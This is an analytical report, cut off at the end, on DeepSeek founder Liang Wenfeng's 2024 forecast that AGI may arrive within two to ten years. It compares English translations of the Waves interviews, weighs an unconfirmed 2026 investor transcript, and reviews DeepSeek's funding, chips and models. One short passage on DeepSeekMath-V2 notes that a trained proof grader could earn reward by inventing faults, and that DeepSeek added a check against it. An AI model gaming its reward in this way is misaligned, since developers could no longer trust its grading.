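# Liang Wenfeng's AGI timeline remarks to 36Kr's Waves, and how they stand in December 2026

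## What Liang said about AGI in 2023 and 2024

Liang Wenfeng, born in 1985, is a Chinese entrepreneur who made his fortune in quantitative trading, which uses mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell, and then founded the AI company DeepSeek. He grew up in a small city in Guangdong, the son of a primary school teacher, and studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University. High-Flyer (幻方), the hedge fund he co-founded in 2015, managed more than 100 billion yuan by 2021. It also bought more chips than most Chinese companies. Yu reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the fund spent about 200 million yuan on a supercomputer with 1,100 graphics processors, and two years later 1 billion yuan on another with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

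The hedge fund High-Flyer started DeepSeek in 2023 as a separate company for large AI models, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) still names the fund as its owner. Most people outside the industry first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, when *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) described it as a former hobby project that was "laying waste to U.S. stocks".

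The company's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the range of intellectual work people can. There is no agreed, precise test for it. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks, a definition that Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* repeats. Liang gave no definition when he made his forecast. The closest is in Yu's 2023 introduction, where High-Flyer says it wants to make "real human-level artificial intelligence".

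Liang rarely talks to journalists. His best-known remarks on AGI come from two interviews with Waves (暗涌, which some translators call "DarkWaves"), a publication of the Chinese business news company 36Kr. Yu Lili wrote up both interviews and Liu Jing edited them. The interviews are fourteen months apart, and only the later one contains a forecast.

### The 2023 interview: an aim without a date

Waves asked why a trading fund would build large AI models. Liang answered that the models had no direct connection with finance, and that AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next". When Waves asked whether DeepSeek would build a general model or one for a particular industry, he said, "We're going to do AGI." He said large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were "probably a necessary step" and already had some early traits of AGI. DeepSeek would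 start with LLMs and move on to models with vision.

Liang also told Yu that human thinking may be a language process, so that a person who believes they are thinking is really weaving language in their head. If that is right, he said, "human-like AGI may be born from LLMs". He presented this as a conjecture to test, and said that finding out whether it was true was what excited him most about the work.

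Liang mentioned two time spans in the conversation, neither of them about AGI. He expected big companies and startups alike to have their own language models "by next year at the latest". He also thought startups would get a chance to enter the market at any point in "the next 20 years", because building applications on top of the models would keep getting easier. The 20-year remark appears a few lines from the discussion of AGI, so a reader skimming the interview could easily mistake it for an AGI timeline.

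### The forecast of July 2024

By the second interview, on 17 July 2024, DeepSeek had set off a price war. Its V2 model, released that May, had cut the cost of running a model to 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which Waves put at about a seventieth of the cost for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the interview is about prices, open source and hiring, with one sentence about AGI's arrival well past the middle.

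Just before it, Waves brought up doubts about AI progress that were common that summer. OpenAI's latest launch had not included GPT-5, many people thought progress was visibly slowing, and many had begun to question the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. Liang said that DeepSeek leaned optimistic and that the industry as a whole seemed to be meeting expectations. He added that OpenAI was not a god and could not stay ahead forever.

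Waves then asked two things at once: how long AGI would take, and what the coordinates of DeepSeek's AGI roadmap were, given its earlier models for code and mathematics and its switch to a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Liang dealt with the time first:

> 可能是 2 年、5 年或者 10 年,总之会在我们有生之年实现

Word by word, that is:

| Chinese | English |
|---|---|
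| 可能 | possibly |
| 是 | is |
| 2 年、5 年 | two years, five years |
| 或者 | or |
| 10 年 | ten years |
| 总之 | in any case, anyway |
| 会 | will |
| 在我们有生之年 | within our lifetimes |
| 实现 | come about, be achieved |

Liang was guessing at the number of years but asserted that AGI would arrive within our lifetimes. He used 可能 ("possibly") with the numbers and 会 ("will") with the lifetime clause, which he introduced with 总之, a word speakers use when they set the details aside and come to the point.

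The Waves interviewer used 你们, the plural "you", to ask the company's view on slowing progress, but switched to the singular 你 to ask when AGI would arrive. So the estimate is Liang's own opinion, and he immediately added that even inside DeepSeek people did not agree on a roadmap. The company did have three bets: mathematics and code, multimodality (a model's ability to handle images, sound or video as well as text), and natural language itself.

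### Where the English versions differ

Most English-speaking readers know the interview through one of two translations. One is *Deepseek*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The other is by Cosmia Nebula, who translated both Waves interviews on a single page. Both translations of the forecast use "could be" for the numbers and a plain "will" for the lifetime clause.

The two translations are less accurate on the sentences around the forecast than on the forecast itself. Liang hedged a good deal in this part of the interview, and each translation omits a hedge that the other keeps.

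| Liang's Chinese | Close rendering | ChinaTalk | Yu, in Cosmia Nebula's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 偏乐观 | leaning optimistic | "relatively optimistic" | "optimistic" |
| 不可能一直冲在前面 | cannot always be out in front | "won't necessarily always be at the forefront" | "can't stay in the front all the time" |
| 有可能通过自我学习就能实现很高的智能 | may reach high intelligence through self-learning alone | "high levels of intelligence can be self-taught" | "has the potential to achieve a high level of intelligence" |
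| 可能多模态……对 AGI 也是必要的 | multimodality … may also be necessary for AGI | "might also be a requirement for AGI" | "is also necessary for AGI" |

The last row matters most for judging Liang's research bets. In the Chinese, 可能 ("might") comes before the whole statement and softens all of it. Cosmia Nebula's translation attaches it to the noun instead, as "the possibility of being multimodal", and so states flatly that AGI needs multimodality. Liang said only that AGI might need it, and he ended the answer by saying that DeepSeek remained open to every possibility.

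ChinaTalk's translation errs in the other direction by dropping a "may". Liang called mathematics and code a closed, verifiable system, like the board game Go, in which a model may be able to teach itself to a high level. Without the "may", the sentence claims that models can already do this reliably. ChinaTalk is more accurate on multimodality, and Cosmia Nebula is more accurate on self-learning.

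### How the forecast gets misread

The sentence comes from the July 2024 interview but is easily misdated to 2023. Cosmia Nebula's page opens with the title and date of the earlier interview and has the later one further down, so someone copying a quotation from it can give the wrong year. Fortune (2025), quoting the second interview in late January 2025, said only that Liang had spoken to Waves "in July". Liang's periods of two, five and ten years end in July 2026, July 2029 and July 2034. Counted from May 2023, each would end fourteen months earlier, the shortest in May 2025.

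It is also a mistake to turn the three numbers into a range such as "two to ten years, most likely five", because Liang gave no probabilities, central estimate or outer limit. Two, five and ten are round figures of the kind people give when they don't know, so an average of them would be meaningless.

Quoting only the numbers is more misleading, because it omits the only part Liang stated without a hedge. Without the clause about "our lifetimes", ten years looks like a deadline, and readers could wrongly conclude that his forecast had failed if AGI hadn't arrived by late 2034. Liang was about 39 when he spoke, so "our lifetimes" plausibly runs into the 2060s, which makes the forecast much safer than it sounds but also much less informative.

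Liang forecast that AGI, the subject of the question, would come about, but he did not say who would build it. AGI built by OpenAI or Google would therefore also fulfil the forecast. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that achieving AGI was DeepSeek's goal (我们的目标还是去实现 AGI), but he was answering a question about price competition and stating an aim, not promising that DeepSeek would succeed.

### How far to trust the texts

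The two interviews are solid sources. Waves published the second one on its WeChat account at 09:01 on 17 July 2024, according to *Unveiling DeepSeek* (Yu, 2024), a third English translation. The Chinese text also circulates in reposts, which someone could have altered. But ChinaTalk's translators linked to the WeChat original and printed a number of Chinese phrases beside their English, and those phrases match the reposted text almost character for character. The only difference in wording is a missing 也 ("also") in the remark about OpenAI not being a god. Both interviews are edited conversations, so some of the phrasing may be Yu's or Liu's.

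The date of the 2023 interview is slightly less certain. Cosmia Nebula gives 22:50 on 23 May, but gives a time for the 2024 interview that is seven hours earlier than the WeChat time. If the same offset applies, the first interview was published early on 24 May, Beijing time.

A third text needs much more caution. In mid-May 2026 DeepSeek held an online meeting for the investors in its first outside funding round, and in July a PDF "claiming to be the transcript", in the words of The Low Down, began to spread on the Chinese internet. It is the most detailed account of Liang's later views, and in it someone again asks him how long AGI will take. But a note at the top says that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Fan and Li wrote on 25 July that Bloomberg had not verified the posts about the meeting, and that DeepSeek had not immediately answered a request for comment.

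The PDF is probably broadly genuine. A month before it appeared, Liu (2026) described the same four-hour meeting in *DeepSeek Financing Story*. The author, Liu Jing, has the same name as the Waves editor. Several remarks match closely. In both accounts, Liang calls his team a group of ordinary people and argues that a company wanting 5% of GDP will lose to one content with 1%, which will in turn lose to one content with 0.1%. In both, an investor asks such long questions that Liang forgets one and needs it repeated.

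DeepSeek's reaction also suggests that the online reports were not pure invention. Fan and Li's sources said the company suspended its next funding round partly because the reports had frustrated Liang. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, published in August, treats the document as real.

The match with Liu doesn't prove that the PDF is genuine, because a forger could have read the June article and worked its anecdotes in. Liu also doesn't report Liang's remarks on the technical route to AGI or its timing, which are the ones that bear on the forecast. The two accounts also differ on the meeting software. Liu says the meeting ran on Tencent's, but in the PDF the host points Liang to a Zoom chat window when the question about AGI's arrival comes up. The host may have used the wrong name.

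The poor transcription is a bigger practical problem. In one exchange, an investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching the level of "Office", and Liang replies that "Office" is a fairly definite target. They are discussing coding agents, so speech-recognition software most likely misheard the names of Anthropic's models Claude Mythos and Claude Opus. Elsewhere, Liang is quoted as saying he founded the company two years ago, but he had founded it three years ago.

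English readers are another step removed from Liang's words. Sinocism (2026) published a bilingual version that Claude translated and Sinocism's staff edited, and the compilers of the Chinese text say they had already lightly edited it. A single figure or year in this version therefore deserves little weight unless Liang repeats it or someone else who was at the meeting also reported it.

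## Why DeepSeek put research before products

Liang said in both Waves interviews that DeepSeek would improve its models and leave most products to other companies. He allowed that AGI could take two years or ten, so DeepSeek needed work that would be worth doing on either timetable. A stronger or cheaper model is useful in both cases, but a product designed around this year's model may be out of date before it earns anything.

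Liang explained the point about products in May 2026, according to the unconfirmed transcript of his investor meeting, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*. He said that if DeepSeek had planned its business six months earlier, it would have chosen advertising and online shopping, and the plan would already have been useless. He compared the consumer market to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon further along the road, and said DeepSeek would pick up seeds on the way but wouldn't stop for them.

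In 2024 he had put it more mildly, telling Waves, in ChinaTalk's translation, that the technology was growing rapidly but its applications were not yet, and that he hoped other companies would build on DeepSeek's models. But he also said nothing would stop DeepSeek from making applications if it needed to.

He reasoned the same way about model design. Most Chinese developers at the time copied the structure of Llama, Meta's openly available model. Liang thought this sensible for a company that wanted a product quickly, but he estimated that Llama was two generations behind the best models in training efficiency and running cost. By copying it, a company aiming at AGI with limited chips would repeat that inefficiency in every larger model.

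DeepSeek's plan suits any AGI date, so it gives the company no milestones to check its progress against. DeepSeek could be far off course for years without finding out.

### The hedge fund's money and chips

Liang told Yu in 2023 that research costs more than copying. He said a company could reproduce a known model in a few training runs, whereas research takes many experiments and comparisons, and so more chips and better staff. He had already talked to venture capital firms, which were wary because they eventually need to sell their stakes and want products early. High-Flyer could fund the research without requiring an exit or early products. Liang said the fund had an adequate research budget and could, if necessary, redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

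High-Flyer also already had its A100 chips, which it bought the year before ChatGPT came out. Yu wrote that no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 graphics processors in 2023, and that the industry commonly saw 10,000 A100s as the minimum for training a large model from scratch. Liang attributed the build-up to curiosity and described it as gradual, from one graphics card to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, so it may not reflect a long-standing plan to build AGI. Some of the research was about how to describe financial markets.

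Liang said the team behind DeepSeek-V2 was mostly new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years out of university, and that it included no one who had returned from abroad. Anyone at DeepSeek could use the training chips without approval, and when an idea looked promising, the company assigned more people and chips to it.

DeepSeek also published its methods and released its models openly. Waves asked whether rivals would copy them. Liang replied that secrecy gives only a temporary lead, that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, and that researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He thought that hard problems attracted the best people, and that competitors would struggle to reproduce the team and its accumulated know-how.

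### DeepSeek-V2 and the price war

V2 is the best early example of this approach. Its new attention design began with one young researcher, who had studied how attention mechanisms were evolving and wanted to try an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work.

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each new token draw on the tokens before it. For every earlier token, the model computes a key, a list of numbers it uses to calculate how relevant that token is, and a value, a list that holds the content to pass on. Because the model writes one token at a time, it keeps these lists in a key-value cache in the chip's memory instead of recomputing them at every step.

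In the standard design, multi-head attention, many attention calculations run side by side, and each of these "heads" has its own keys and values. With *h* heads and lists of *d* numbers, the cache takes 2 × *h* × *d* numbers for every token, in every layer of the model. In long conversations the cache can fill the chip's memory, which limits how many users one chip can serve at once. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves space in three steps:

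1. The model compresses the information behind all of a token's keys and values into one much shorter list.
2. It stores only that list, plus a small extra piece that marks the token's position.
3. When a later token needs the keys and values, the model works from the short list, using a conversion it learned in training.

According to Waves, MLA needs 5–13% as much memory as the standard design. At that rate, the cache space the standard design uses for one conversation would hold roughly eight to twenty. The saving applies only to the cache, not to the model's weights, but it lets a chip serve more people at once, which lowers the cost per person. Waves also credited V2's mixture-of-experts design, which reduced computation.

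DeepSeek passed the saving on to customers by pricing V2 at about a seventh of what it cost to run the largest Llama 3 model of the time, by Waves' estimate. Liang said this still left a small profit. Zhipu, another Chinese startup, cut prices five days later, though according to Liang only on an entry-level product. ByteDance then cut its flagship model's price to match DeepSeek's, and other large companies followed. Liang believed the large companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were selling at a loss.

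Liang said he hadn't meant to start a price war. The sequence of events fits that but doesn't prove it, since DeepSeek could also have set its price far below everyone else's to get noticed.

By 2026 the profit was no longer small, if the transcript is right. Liang told investors that DeepSeek priced access to its models to recover its hardware costs in about ten months. Over a five-year life, the hardware would bring in six times its cost. He argued that the price was still restrained, because doubling it would hardly reduce use and nearly double revenue.

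The same arithmetic is why he thinks DeepSeek can afford to release its models openly. Other companies can run the models, but not as cheaply, so they cannot undercut DeepSeek when it charges six times its cost. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its cost, a rival with costs twenty times higher could still offer a lower price.

### The compute gap in 2024 and 2026

Cheap models also mattered to Liang because he thought Chinese developers started at a disadvantage. In 2024 he estimated that the best Chinese models might need twice as much computation as the best international ones to get the same result, because their structure and training methods were weaker. He thought they might also learn less from their data, and so need twice as much of it and the computation to process it.

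Training computation is roughly the computation per token times the number of tokens, so doubling both quadruples the total. This assumes that the two weaknesses are separate. If a better design also helps a model learn more from each token, the estimate counts part of the gap twice and the true figure is below four. Liang used round numbers and said "might", so his estimate is best read as "several times".

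That estimate covers only how well Chinese developers used their chips and leaves out how many they could get, which by 2026 had become Liang's main complaint. In the transcript he says DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview had cited a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had more than 50,000. Liang had a reason to count low because he was raising money for chips, but the difference is large, and Patel was guessing from outside the company.

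Liang said the largest US models had about 800 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses to process each piece of text), while China's largest had some tens of billions. US labs rarely publish such figures, so the 800 billion is his estimate. He reckoned that DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a model of that size, not counting chips for research. Huawei had promised DeepSeek 16,000, about a twelfth of the Huawei chips it would need. He expected Huawei's production to remain a bottleneck through 2028.

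DeepSeek therefore planned to get the most out of models with tens of billions of active parameters, then move to around 150 billion. Liang hoped to start training a model of that size by the end of 2026. Efficiency research supported this plan because a design that needs less compute lets the same chips train a larger model.

Even within one answer, Liang's estimates of the lag behind the US range from six months to two years. He settled on a slogan: one to two years behind, with a twentieth of the computing power. Elsewhere in the meeting he said that within the year Chinese models might be able to replace the foreign ones then on sale. The lag depends on which models are compared, and he thought the gap with the largest unreleased US model was much wider.

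The 2024 estimate and the 2026 figure of a twentieth measure different things, so they don't show that DeepSeek went from four times less efficient to twenty times more. The 2024 estimate compares the resources needed to get the same result at the same time, while the 2026 figure allows DeepSeek an extra year or two, by which time others have shown what works and everyone's methods have improved.

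### Raising money after all

When Waves asked in 2024 about raising money, Liang said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to do so. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Less than two years later, DeepSeek opened its first outside funding round. The round closed in June 2026 and raised $7 billion, Fan and Li reported.

Liang was the largest investor in his own company, contributing about 20 billion of some 51 billion yuan, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). Every outside investor except a state AI fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and got no votes.

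DeepSeek suspended the second round in July. By 22 October, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the company had completed a $15 billion round, nearly double its initial target (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*, 2026). Three days later, 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, still described the round as not yet closed, so some of the money may not have arrived by then. The two rounds total more than 150 billion yuan.

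DeepSeek is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters reported in September that the company had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities for a listing on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). 孔 wrote that, as of late October, DeepSeek planned to file its prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

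Part of the reason is chips. In May, Liang warned investors that without money for computing and for keeping its best people, DeepSeek could lose momentum, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek拟明年第二季度在上海上市，梁文锋开启新融资* (2026), which summarised another Wall Street Journal report. But in the transcript he doubts that DeepSeek could find enough reasonably priced chips to spend even 20 billion yuan in 2026. It then raised about five times that in the second round alone, so the chips it could buy this year don't explain the round's size.

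The need to keep staff explains more of it. DeepSeek had given its researchers share options, but with no outside investors the options had no market price, and rivals were offering very high pay. 金融界 listed a main contributor to DeepSeek's V3 model who left for Xiaomi, and a core researcher on its R1 model whom ByteDance hired for a package of nearly 100 million yuan. Hard problems may have attracted these people, as Liang said in 2024, but they weren't always enough to keep them. Each loss hurt because DeepSeek was small. It had only about 300 employees in September and was hiring 150 more, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026). Liang told investors that a stable team was the company's one core interest, and that the funding round had done much to secure it by giving the options real value.

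One could fairly argue that all this abandons the research-first stance. In 2024 Liang said that more investment did not mean more innovation, and that China lacked confidence and organisation, not capital. By 2026 he was tracing almost every difference with the US, including in talent, to computing resources, and said that China's lower investment was part of the cause. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026) points out that public shareholders may also want profits sooner than he does. DeepSeek already shows signs of commercial pressure. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026), a second-hand summary, mentions a decision to raise prices for access to the models.

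Liang sees products as by-products of the work toward AGI. He told investors that DeepSeek has to build each generation of models anyway, and that selling access to them takes only a few people and no sales team. When an investor asked how he would balance pure research against public shareholders, he thought he could have both. If progress stopped altogether, he said, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its existing models, and even that might support a listed company.

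So far the terms of the deals support him. Investors without votes can't easily force a change of direction, and DeepSeek kept its pre-money valuation at about 500 billion yuan in the second round even though investor demand had doubled the round's size. But his reply is easiest to believe while DeepSeek has enough chips for both customers and research. If demand for chips grows faster than supply, Liang will have to choose between them, and a listed company would have to explain that choice to shareholders every quarter.

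### Belief or recruitment?

Liang clearly has something to gain from talking about AGI. He told investors, while raising money, that the vision brings good people together and gives DeepSeek an organisational advantage over companies that exist to sell products. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported the same message to investors in May, which helps confirm that he said it but not that he was right.

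But Liang probably means what he says about the goal, even if it also helps him hire, because he and DeepSeek took risks and passed up chances to profit in ways that a recruiting slogan wouldn't require. DeepSeek spent months on an attention design that could have failed, gave its models away, and made little effort to profit from the surge of users in early 2025. Liang himself put about 20 billion yuan into the first round.

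Liang's sincerity about pursuing AGI is weak evidence about when it will arrive, though. His strategy makes sense whether AGI takes two years or ten, so it doesn't show which he expects. Even his rush to buy chips fits any timetable, since by his figures they pay for themselves in ten months.

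## What DeepSeek's later models show about the three bets

Liang made three bets: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language. He properly explained his reasoning only for the first, which he compared to Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had already shown in 2017 that a program could learn Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy.

DeepSeek was already working on the equivalent for mathematics when Liang spoke. Its DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024 had introduced the training method behind its best-known later result. So the bet's success is good evidence of Liang's judgement about research, but weaker evidence that he can predict events years ahead.

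### Mathematics and code

DeepSeek tested the idea most directly with R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025 alongside the better-known R1. Developers usually teach a model to solve problems by showing it worked solutions. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero none. It took V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Each round went as follows:

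1. The model receives a question with a known answer, and an instruction to write out its reasoning before answering.
2. It writes a group of different answers to that question, 16 in R1-Zero's case.
3. A simple program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in coding it runs tests. It also checks the format, but nothing grades the reasoning.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
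5. It then makes the text of the above-average answers more likely and that of the below-average answers less likely, within limits that stop the model changing too much at once.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an adjustment of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

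More generally, if a share *p* of the answers is right, each right answer gets +√((1 − *p*)/*p*), so rarer successes score higher. One success in sixteen gets +3.87. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method only works on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

DeepSeek measured progress on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are all whole numbers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question many times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. The January 2025 preprint gave the same starting accuracy and the same 86.7%, but 71.0% instead of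 77.9% for single answers. Longer training probably explains the difference, since the Nature paper describes a jump late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

The 2024 problems were already online when DeepSeek trained V3, so the model may have seen some of them. But that can't easily explain the gain, because R1-Zero started from the same base model and at first got most of the problems wrong. During training, its answers also grew much longer, and it began rechecking its steps and trying other approaches without being given examples.

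R1-Zero still learned less on its own than AlphaGo Zero did. Go supplies endless new positions, whereas people had to write R1-Zero's problems and provide the answers. Its base model had also been trained on a vast amount of human text, including mathematics. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples and later added general writing tasks.

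Checking only the final answer also misses cases where a model reaches the right number by bad reasoning. Olympiad problems often ask for a proof, so there may be no number to check. DeepSeek tried to address this in November 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025), which trained a model to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and list their faults, starting from proofs that human experts had graded. The grader could earn its reward by giving the right mark and inventing faults, so DeepSeek added a second check on whether the faults were real.

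They then trained a proof-writing model against this grader, rewarding it in part for assessing its own proofs accurately. As the proofs got harder to grade, they ran the grader many times on each one and used the combined results as new training data. This entirely replaced human grading in the last two rounds. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation on each problem, writing many proofs and repeatedly revising them.

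On 1 December 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released the general model V3.2 and a variant, V3.2-Speciale, trained only on reasoning tasks and with a smaller penalty for long answers. Speciale's training also used data and rewards from DeepSeekMath-V2. According to the V3.2 technical report, Speciale scored 35 out of 42 at the same Mathematical Olympiad and solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, where it would have placed second.

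Less than a year and a half after the interview, DeepSeek had shown that training on checkable problems could take a model to gold-medal level, so Liang had picked a good direction. But OpenAI had made the same bet, and in September 2024, four months before R1, it previewed o1, a model it had also trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

### Multimodality

Liang said AGI might need multimodality and, in ChinaTalk's translation, "engagement with the real human world". For the next two years DeepSeek treated multimodality as a side project.

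Janus-Pro, released a week after R1, could both describe and generate pictures. It used a separate component to encode images for each task, because recognising what is in a picture requires different information from drawing one. The larger version had 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of V3's total.

In October 2025, *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) tested whether a picture of a page could stand in for its text and take up less of a model's working memory. When the picture used about a tenth as many tokens as the text, the model recovered roughly 97% of the text correctly. At a twentieth, accuracy fell to about 60%. Although the research used images, much of its purpose was to handle long texts using fewer tokens.

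DeepSeek's main models could still read only text when the company released an experimental version of V4-Flash with multimodal abilities on 21 August 2026. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026) contrasted this version with the text-only original. Three weeks after that release, V4.1-Flash became DeepSeek's first main model with built-in vision. It accepts text and images but produces only text. DeepSeek has since begun offering speech recognition and speech synthesis to app developers.

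In the unconfirmed transcript of the May 2026 investor meeting, Liang says that V4 or its successors will support multimodality natively. The PDF was circulating in July, before either of these releases, so the statement is weak evidence that the transcript is authentic. But an outsider could have guessed this, since most rival models already handled images.

In the transcript, Liang also explains why DeepSeek was in no hurry to add multimodality. He calls it a component, like search, and says it isn't part of the main line of work on intelligence. A model without it can't do some tasks, but the training methods can still be developed on the others. He says DeepSeek will have to add it eventually and that it matters a lot for consumer products. He also places video generation and 3D outside the main line, and says DeepSeek won't work on them.

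That is a clear drop in priority for one of his three bets, but it doesn't contradict what he said in 2024, because a component can be necessary even if it isn't a current priority. DeepSeek's record shows that a company can make a lot of progress in mathematics and code without images. It can't show whether AGI needs them, because DeepSeek hasn't built AGI.

### Natural language

The bet on natural language is the hardest to judge, because Liang didn't say what would count as winning it. If his 2023 conjecture about thought and language is right, making general language models better should eventually lead to human-like intelligence. DeepSeek has certainly kept making them better:

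| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 (preview) | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output |

V3 and V3.2 are the same size, so the progress between them came from better training and a more efficient attention design. V4-Pro was much larger. DeepSeek (2026) said in *DeepSeek V4 Preview Release* that V4-Pro rivalled the best closed models and that V4 already did much of the company's own agentic coding. DeepSeek (2026) announced the full release on 13 August, with further improvements for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

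DeepSeek soon replaced V4-Pro with a smaller model, V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) reports that tests by several parties had put the new model ahead of V4-Pro in performance, speed and cost. From 14 September, DeepSeek redirected all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash. The new model has separate parts for reading and writing, so it can use 8 billion parameters to read its input and 16 billion to write its reply. Its key-value cache takes up a quarter as much of the chip's fast memory as the previous generation's.

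As of 23 November, the newest model on DeepSeek's release list was V4.1-Flash-1017, from 17 October. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017* (DeepSeek, 2026) reports that the company used "reinforcement learning with self-feedback" to make the model better at building whole projects, such as games and 3D scenes.

DeepSeek may be close to releasing a larger model, V4.1-Pro. On 8 November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had begun testing it on some users. The report relied on a developer's private test of 50 tasks, in which the model offered as V4-Pro passed 32, up from 24 in August. But DeepSeek was by then sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, so if the developer used the ordinary API, the test may have measured the smaller model.

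How well these models score depends a lot on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek said in September that V4.1-Flash beat two Chinese rivals, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, on several coding and agent benchmarks, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). DeepSeek also claimed that the model beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests.

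Independent results are less flattering. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge:

| Model | Developer | Index v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | 50 |
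| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek (China) | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI (China) | 32 |

DeepSeek's newest model tied with GLM-5.3 and scored below the smallest of Anthropic's current models. The leaders have since moved further ahead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists its score as 65, probably on the same version of the index.

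DeepSeek had nearly four-fifths of the leader's score on the previous version of the index, 4.3.2, compared with just over half on the new one. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the model 45 on the old version, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its Chinese rival 55, about 3 points behind the leader. The new version's tests are harder, and 60% of the index now rests on private questions or answers, which developers can't tune their models to. Either change could have widened the gap.

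DeepSeek does much better on value for money. Running the older index cost $0.26 per task with its model and $2.11 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparison also includes only a small DeepSeek model, because V4.1-Pro isn't out. The scores fairly measure what DeepSeek currently offers but probably understate what its methods could do in a larger model.

Liang sees no sign that language models are running out of room to improve. In the transcript he says that DeepSeek chose its model sizes by what it could afford, and that any talk of scaling reaching its limit applies to Silicon Valley, because Chinese companies haven't got that far. The bet on language is still going well, but even years of further improvement might not show whether language alone is enough for AGI.

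### Whether success on checkable tasks carries over

Liang himself raised the most important doubt about the mathematics and code bet. According to the transcript, he told investors that chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, had already passed the best humans at olympiad problems and programming, but had stopped there without reaching AGI. He must have meant the whole field, because the best contestants still beat DeepSeek's own V3.2-Speciale in some of these contests.

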